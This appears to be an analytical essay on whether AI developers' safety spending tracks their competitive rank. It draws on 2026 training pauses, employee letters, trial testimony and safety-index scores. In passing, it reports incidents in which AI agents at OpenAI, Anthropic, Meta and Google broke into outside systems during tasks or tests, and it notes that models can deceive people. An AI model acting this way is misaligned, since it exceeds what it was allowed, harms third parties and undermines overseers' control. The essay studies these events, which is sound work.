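OpenAI went further in September, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause hurt the company's competitive position and that they had accepted this without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI was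 tightening its safeguards a year and a half after its 2025 framework had allowed it to loosen them if a careless rival released a dangerous model.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

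In September, GPT-6 Astra was about seven weeks ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. If GPT-6.1 was otherwise ready when OpenAI halted it, the company gave up about as much time as its whole lead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2. OpenAI's lead was therefore too small to explain why it was willing to wait.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

In a 30 November essay that also calls for new laws, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that he said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

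Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the details of what Anthropic was doing meanwhile:

- It had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including senior team leaders.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
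- It would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. It could still use the model for safety and security research once it had cleared the model for internal use.

The staff moves are probably the most direct evidence of a change in safety investment at any of the four companies. They affected roughly 2–4% of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees. Olson's March estimate implied that Anthropic had fewer than 173 full-time safety staff, so another 100 would be a big increase even if the company had hired many more since then. Some of those who moved went to information security, though, which Olson may have counted differently.

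These people also came from teams that make models more capable or run them for customers, so moving them raised safety's share of the staff as well as the number of people working on it.

The delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month.

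Customers had noticed little by then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called launch delays costly. The pause will probably cost Anthropic more in the short term than starting pretraining later, because a model that hasn't begun training wouldn't earn anything for months anyway.

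### Did the leaders have room to slow down?

One explanation for these delays is that OpenAI and Anthropic could wait without losing their lead over other developers. They were the top two, and Alberto doubted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that anyone else would catch up.

But neither company was far ahead of the other. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's best public model was already about seven weeks behind OpenAI's in September, so Anthropic had no lead to give up, whereas it might have had one with Mythos. A six-week release delay could have nearly doubled the gap if OpenAI hadn't slowed down too, though starting pretraining later doesn't have to delay a release by the same amount.

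The companies had more room to slow down relative to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Keeping an American model private for six more months also makes Chinese companies wait longer to learn from it, so a release delay may shrink the lead less than it seems to. A limit on training would shrink it more, though ChinaTalk thinks the United States would probably stay ahead.

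This suggests a narrower own-lead version, in which what matters is the gap between American and Chinese companies. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei wrote in September that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they led authoritarian states. That limit also applies to Google and Meta, so it may explain why American companies thought they could slow down, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic did more than the others.

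Meta's delay of a Muse model is evidence against the claim that a developer's safety investment depends on its competitive rank. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed the model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, even though Meta was in third place and had a strong reason to hurry. A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test, which is a more obvious reason for the delay than its ranking. Zuckerberg was also arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, which gave him an incentive to present the delay as a safety decision. A company might also delay a model because it isn't good enough yet.

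Unlike OpenAI, the companies behind the two leaders don't appear to have stopped training their best models, nor do they appear to have moved staff to safety on Anthropic's scale. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay on the day it came out, and so did Elon Musk, who runs the developer of Grok. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon that month. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. Google therefore kept up a fast pace while Anthropic was waiting, though this doesn't show that it skipped any tests.

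This difference is the best support for the rank version in the 2026 record. It also resembles the careful leader and racing follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader can pause while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the article, the follower stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and taking away its chips doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, Meta's own hacking incident could have made it more careful without changing its rank.

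But leaders could also pause more often because their models tend to reach dangerous capabilities first. OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments because the model might have become very good at hacking. A follower's model may be months away from that threshold and may not need those safeguards yet. To tell whether earlier dangerous capabilities or a comfortable lead explains the pauses, we would need to see what Google and Meta do when their models reach the level that made OpenAI stop.

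### Incidents, public anger and regulation

The other main explanation is that a series of security incidents, public anger and the prospect of regulation pushed companies to slow down. All four companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems:

| Disclosed | Company | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude had hacked three organizations, which the company discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
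| 5 August | Meta | A Muse model reached the internet and hacked a company during a test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May |

KTVU reports that Google disclosed its incident only after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Incidents evidently didn't make every company change its plans immediately. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, although it had to account for three hacked organizations. OpenAI had the most alarming incident and announced the biggest pause that summer, so the severity of the incident may have mattered more than the company's competitive position.

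OpenAI's competitive position changed little between June and September, from nearly level with Anthropic to slightly ahead. During that time it stopped training models, added expensive monitoring and tightened its standards. The attack on Hugging Face can explain much of this, but such a small change in position can't.

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's delay. But in his September essay he gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for companies to slow down, and wrote that every developer should act as if it had happened to them. An incident at a rival could therefore have influenced Anthropic's decision even if no incident of its own did.

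His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR, which Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, the company might lose more progress from a six-week delay than it would have in 2025, but it would also have less time to understand each model before building the next one.

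Amodei also argued in September that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling more powerful ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have more to study. If he is right, companies gain more safety from a delay now than they did when GPT-4 had its long lead, so they might delay more often even though their leads are much shorter.

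OpenAI announced its August slowdown a week after Senator Bernie Sanders sent a letter asking leading companies to stop developing AI, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. But OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown began, so it may have started before the letter.

In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how many people's existing anger about data centers merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents from about early August. By mid-September, with congressional elections 51 days away, legislators saw a chance to win votes by cracking down on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else.

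Fear of regulation probably explains companies' statements better than their actions. Four rival leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, when doing so required nothing of them. OpenAI had already paused training by then. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and the White House later settled for a promise by six companies to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Anthropic kept its delay after that promise, although no federal rule required it to wait. Congress could still have acted, but Anthropic no longer had an obvious reason to expect the White House to slow it down if it didn't slow itself down.

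### Is slowing down a way to stay ahead?

Some critics think Anthropic wanted a slowdown to protect its lead. A leading company may find it easier to stay ahead if everyone has to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that regulation aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out.

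David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the White House, had suggested in July that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its closed models from competition. At the time, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, was approaching the performance of American models at a lower cost. Amodei denied the accusation, according to Quartz (2026).

In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, it would show that they only wanted regulations that favored them. Anthropic was vulnerable to this criticism at first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company's only unilateral promise was to let outside evaluators work inside it. Slowing down depended on agreements with other companies and governments.

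Anthropic's later delay is partial evidence against Sacks's accusation, because a company can't protect its lead by slowing down alone while Google keeps releasing models. OpenAI's pauses, which began before his challenge, are also hard to explain as an attempt to hold back rivals. The accusation fits Amodei's proposed laws better, since they would bind everyone. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new frontier model to help build better ones. A leader might gain from that rule if followers had to wait just as long after catching up. But the rule could also hurt the leader most, because it would have the best models for research and couldn't use them for up to three months.

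In response to critics, Anthropic's Amodei argued that voluntary promises aren't enough because one careless developer could endanger the public even if the rest were careful. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would let companies take precautions without putting themselves at a disadvantage, InfoCom reports. These arguments could reflect real concern about safety, a desire for rivals to bear the same burden, or both.

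Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that a company that cares about safety has a reason to lead, because others are then more likely to copy its practices, though leading also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stick to its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He also thought that the outside evaluators meant to make such claims easier to check weren't getting the full access that the companies had promised.

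Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors don't seem to have punished the company for waiting. The rise is hard to interpret, however, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

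## What employees say about the cause

Launch dates and testing times don't show why a company hurried or held back. Employees may know, and a number of them have spoken publicly since 2024. What they say supports a link between competitive position and safety investment only if they report that managers gave up safety work because a rival had caught up or soon might. A complaint that managers preferred products to safety isn't enough, because it describes a desire for revenue, which a company can have just as much when it is ahead.

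### Complaints from 2024

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. According to The Decoder, his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled to get computing power.

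Leike is a good witness to how OpenAI divided its chips because he co-led the team that was asking for them. He blamed products and the leaders' priorities, and didn't name a rival. The years he complained about also include the long period when GPT-4 had no close competitor, so his account fits a company absorbed in a popular product better than one that had fallen behind. Lawfare drew a different conclusion from his posts, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, which could also have happened without competition.

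Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", but didn't mention rivals or a race. Competition could be one of those incentives, because losing a lead costs money, but a company with no rivals would also have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Alongside its report on the letter, the New York Post (2024) printed a statement that described companies as "racing to develop and deploy" more powerful AI.

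Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, so the letter is mostly evidence about one company. It gives no examples of a company cutting safety work. The signatories mainly wanted protection for employees who criticize their employers. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its non-profit mission, and the trial began in April 2026. Witnesses under oath have more reason to be accurate than people posting on X, but they can only answer the questions lawyers ask. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to WTOP News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Witnesses had little chance to discuss how rivals affected safety budgets,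 so their silence is weak evidence that rivals had no effect.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. She said that people commonly talked about safety when she joined in 2021, but that over time "it became more like a product-focused organization". She left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team.

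Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that the company probably needed significant funding. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also agreed that commercial products required computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Competition could still have caused the change she described, because how much a laboratory has to raise depends partly on what its rivals spend. Her testimony is stronger evidence that the change happened than of any particular reason for it.

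Other witnesses blamed Sam Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who now runs her own AI company, testified that he had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, a former board member, described lies and resistance to oversight. Murati had nonetheless wanted Altman to stay because she feared the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

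A chief executive might skip a safety review because he is in a hurry or because he thinks the review is pointless. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. He asked an expert on non-profits to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review, so the expert's criticism doesn't establish that Altman did. If he did, it would count against the own-lead version, because OpenAI was still comfortably ahead when it released the model in November 2023.

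The people who spoke most directly about a race to build AGI were poorly placed to know how it affected OpenAI's safety work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, warned of a "winner take all" struggle. He could explain the dangers of such a race but had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's budgets.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk described OpenAI as consumed by profit. But he owns a competitor, as the judge remarked before the jury came in. Altman testified in reply that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

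Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, testified about a 2018 meeting where Musk announced he was leaving the board. Achiam told Musk that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded like a race and seemed unsafe and reckless, according to ifanr, a Chinese technology site. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's account shows that OpenAI staff worried about racing long before ChatGPT, but it concerns Musk's plans for Tesla rather than OpenAI's own work.

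### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

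Competition had thus become a central part of the complaint, and executives had joined in. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders among the signatories. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

But the statement is about speed. A company may be unable to slow down alone and still be able to spend more on safety. The signatories' public comments, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied from the letter's website, are more informative. Roughly a quarter of the 70 comments mention a race or competitive pressure. Most of these are worried about the pace of progress or about rivalry between countries, and only a few connect the pressure to safety work inside companies:

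- Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that all the laboratories seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks".
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that commercial pressures kept growing and that safety got only momentary attention "before it's right back to the race again".
- Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, said he had seen the pace of AI put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety, although he didn't think that pace was dangerous yet.

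Wolverton comes closest to linking safety investment to competitive position, but he thinks competition restrains every laboratory, including the leader. His view, like the similar testing times at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, supports an effect of competition on the whole industry. None of the 70 people wrote that their company did more for safety when it was ahead or less when it fell behind.

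Some employees also overestimated how much competition constrained their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made a similar point two days later. OpenAI announced a two-week training pause in August, which was an exception to Gao's claim, though Gao could still be right about longer pauses.

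OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which made it safer for employees to sign. The endorsements also suggest that the explanation suited the companies, since blaming competition places the cause outside them and makes governments responsible for fixing it. The employees may well be right, but they were partly repeating what their employers had already said in public.

### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

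Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

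Coxon was much more careful in an interview with Axios, so this supports the claim less strongly than it seems to. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His warning about corner-cutting at Anthropic was a prediction. He was afraid of what would happen as the pressure grew, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

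Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, although the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years "at the lab". He worked on pretraining, where he would have seen how fast the company was moving but perhaps not how it set its safety budget.

Coxon says people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, which may be his most useful observation. If he is right, safety effort could depend on how threatened managers feel, and a company with a real lead might not notice that it has room to slow down. The fear could also be an excuse. ETV Bharat reports that shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had announced measures to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict.

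In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired published a letter to the company's leaders, arguing that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The dispute isn't evidence that competition reduced safety work, but other employees may now be more reluctant to speak, even if the firings were justified.

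### The causes they name

| Who | Role | Main cause named | Rivals mentioned in the published account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-led a safety team at OpenAI | Products and leaders' priorities | No |
| 13 signatories, June 2024 | Mostly current or former OpenAI staff | Financial incentives | No |
| Campbell, May 2026 | Former OpenAI safety employee | Shift from research to products | No |
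| Murati and McCauley, May 2026 | Former executive and former board member at OpenAI | Altman's conduct | No |
| 1,134 signatories, July 2026 | Mostly Anthropic and OpenAI staff | Competitive pressure | Yes, other companies and countries |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher | The race between companies | Yes, OpenAI, Anthropic and foreign competitors |

The witnesses who described OpenAI up to 2024 mostly blamed products, money or Altman, while those who described the industry in 2026 blamed the race between AI developers. OpenAI testers had already cited competitive pressure to the Financial Times in 2025, so that explanation was spreading before the July letter.

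One possible reason for the change is that the race got closer after GPT-4's long lead. Another is that different people were speaking. Former employees can blame an old boss fairly freely, whereas current employees can blame the race without accusing their own managers. The July letter also asked for international coordination, which meant explaining why companies couldn't slow down separately.

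A few people spoke in both periods. Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee, and he and Leike both signed the 2026 letter as Anthropic staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both letters and wrote in 2026 that there were incentives to go as fast as possible "even if there are risks". They may have come to see competition as more important, or may have thought all along that it was one problem among several.

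### Who speaks, and what they could see

People who are satisfied with their company's safety work rarely resign over it, so public resignations overrepresent dissatisfied employees. Letters have a similar problem. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, used LinkedIn staff counts to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the July letter by that evening. Those who hadn't signed may have disagreed, been too busy or never heard of it.

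Contracts and shares also affect who speaks. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies not to enforce bans on disparagement or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so unlike most of his colleagues, he had no stake in the company's value to protect.

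Staff who stayed say safety work is struggling to keep up with more capable models. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in July that safety teams had to "sprint to prevent new risks" every few months. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than staff had expected. Staff could make these complaints even if their company were steadily adding safety researchers.

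Hardly any of these witnesses would have seen both the safety budget and the company's plans for dealing with competitors. Leike knew when managers refused his team computing power, but he may not have known whether they wanted the chips to serve existing customers, to respond to a rival or for something else. Murati, as technology chief, was probably in a better position to know, but her reported testimony was mainly about Altman's honesty.

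### The missing survey

A survey could reach employees who never resign or sign letters, but nobody appears to have published a survey of AI company staff about competitive pressure. *Coordinated Pausing* cites the closest one, a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This result shows what the experts think companies should do, but it doesn't explain what stops companies from pausing.

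A more useful survey would go to a random sample of staff, including product managers and the people who set budgets. It would ask about specific decisions, for example whether a manager had shortened a safety test in the past three months, what reason the manager gave and whether anyone had mentioned a rival's launch. Researchers could repeat the questions whenever a different company took the lead and compare each company's answers with its earlier ones. They would have to guarantee anonymity, since nearly a quarter of the July letter's signers withheld their names even though the letter criticized no particular company.

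## Safety ratings compared with competitive rank

Outside raters score many AI companies at once, while most employees know only one or two from the inside. The raters' scores can therefore be used to test whether leaders do more for safety than followers at a given time. Companies near the frontier do tend to get better ratings, but the ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, and the order of the top companies depends on the measure used.

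### What the raters score

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The institute's staff collected company documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

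| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores only the companies' published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it rated them on 65 criteria, giving 0% if a framework didn't mention a principle and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

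Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which fits poorly with the idea that more competitive developers get better safety ratings. Google had led Epoch's index that spring, while Meta's Llama 4 had just disappointed. Google DeepMind's score had also fallen since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, although its models had become more competitive.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the part of its index on safety frameworks, so the two ratings aren't fully independent. A third rating, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, had editions in October 2023 and May 2024 and measures how open companies are about their models, not how safe they are.

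*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve safety frameworks and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. The ratings therefore mostly rank companies that all fall far short of the raters' standard.

On 5 November 2026, the Associated Press covered an analysis of Anthropic by METR, an "independent monitoring group". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which carries the story, shows that METR studied the speed of Anthropic's development. METR did not rate the company's safety or compare it with others.

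METR's analysis is more useful for measuring competitive position because it includes unreleased models, which a ranking of public models would miss. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October that it hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What four companies can show

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is 1 - 6D/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

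In the July 2026 index, the four companies rank on safety in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta. When the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI led the ECI with GPT-5.5 Pro. If Anthropic was second, Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth, the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI would each differ by one place between the two lists, so D would be 2 and the correlation would be 1 - 12/60, or 0.8.

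That is weak support for the claim, because four companies can be ordered in only 24 ways, and eight of those give a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most -0.8. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate this strongly a third of the time. Even a perfect match wouldn't be convincing by itself. Unrelated rankings would match or reverse perfectly 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time, so no result from four companies can get below the usual 5% threshold.

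The order behind OpenAI is also uncertain, and small changes make a big difference:

| Safety measure | Assumed order of competitive position | Correlation | Chance of a result this strong if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 1.0 | 8% |
| Index score | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | 0.8 | 33% |
| Index score | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | 0.4 | 75% |
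| Index score | Total revenue: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI | -0.6 | 42% |
| Published safety research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | 0.4 | 75% |

The first row could be right for later in June. Days after the institute's cut-off, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Epoch's scores for it and GPT-5.5 Pro were too close to rank one above the other. Moving the comparison by about a week could raise the correlation from 0.8 to 1 without any company changing its safety work. A newer comparison would have the same problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

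Ranking the companies by revenue instead of capability reverses the result. Google and Meta take in far more money than Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly from advertising, but get lower safety scores. The correlation is therefore negative whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks third. Counting only revenue from AI models would probably put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and make the correlation positive again. Either measure is defensible, because total revenue pays for delays, while AI revenue is closer to what a company could lose to a rival.

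### Adding xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

A correlation across nine companies can be statistically significant. Suppose the four companies also had the four best models, in the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta. If the other five followed in random order, the correlation would average about 0.82. Two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, only about 1% of the time. Even if the other five followed in the reverse of their safety order, the correlation would be 0.65, just short of significance.

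Most of this correlation comes from the gap between the top four companies and the lower five, so it doesn't show that a company does more for safety with each place it gains in the ranking. The two groups also differ in ways that have little to do with competitive pressure. Four of the lower five are Chinese or French, and none of those four has published its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation.

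Those four also release models with open weights. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is fair for some indicators, since a company can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. But a company that releases open weights can still test for dangerous capabilities before release. It can also answer the index's survey, which Mistral didn't do.

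xAI is the most useful addition because it is an American company that trains large models and does have a framework. It got a failing grade, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. This fits the rank version, although a company with other owners might have behaved differently in the same position.

### Counts of published safety research

The index also includes a count of each company's published research on extreme risks, such as studies of what happens inside models and tests for dangerous capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled most of the list, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The figures for 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover OpenAI's longest lead:

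| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Alibaba had four publications, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none.

OpenAI published the smallest amount of relevant research of the three leading laboratories in 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead, and six times as much in 2024, when it lost that lead. The own-lead version predicts the opposite. However, research takes months to publish, so some of the 2024 papers probably came from work that OpenAI began while it was comfortably ahead. Anthropic published the most in 2025, when it was behind for the whole year.

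A count like this gives major and minor results equal weight and isn't adjusted for the size of the company. It also omits work that a company doesn't publish, which could include its most practical work, such as monitoring its own agents.

### Did scores move with competitive position?

Comparing each company with itself across editions of the index removes some of the differences between companies. Anthropic is the best case. It was behind OpenAI on the ECI in July 2025 and nearly level by June 2026. Its index score went from 2.64 to 2.66, on a scale with plenty of room above that. If Anthropic invested more in safety as it caught up, the increase didn't show up in its index score.

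Anthropic has come first in all four editions, although other companies led Epoch's index when at least the first three came out. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic was the only company to get a C, and Meta failed, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

Google DeepMind's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose from 1.76 in July 2025 to 2.08 in the winter 2025 edition, around the time Gemini 3 Pro took the lead. But six of the seven companies in both editions improved, including DeepSeek, whose score nearly tripled. In the next edition, seven of eight companies' scores fell. When almost every score moves in the same direction, changes in grading or across the industry are more likely explanations than competitive position.

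Meta was the exception in 2026. Its safety rating rose from 1.10 to 1.32 after it released Muse Spark and became more competitive. This fits the own-lead version, but the rise is smaller than most of the changes in DeepSeek's rating, and Meta's new leaders and revised framework could also explain it.

xAI's score fell by almost half. The company didn't answer the institute's survey for the first time, and it got a failing grade for current harms after its Grok chatbot produced sexualized images of real people, including minors. The institute had also added two indicators in that area, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The lower score therefore combines less disclosure, worse conduct and a changed test, and none of these requires xAI to have cut its safety budget.

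Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in the 2026 table because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

### Why ratings are a poor measure of spending

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget, the size of its safety staff or the share of its computing power used for safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, for example, because they rarely publish this.

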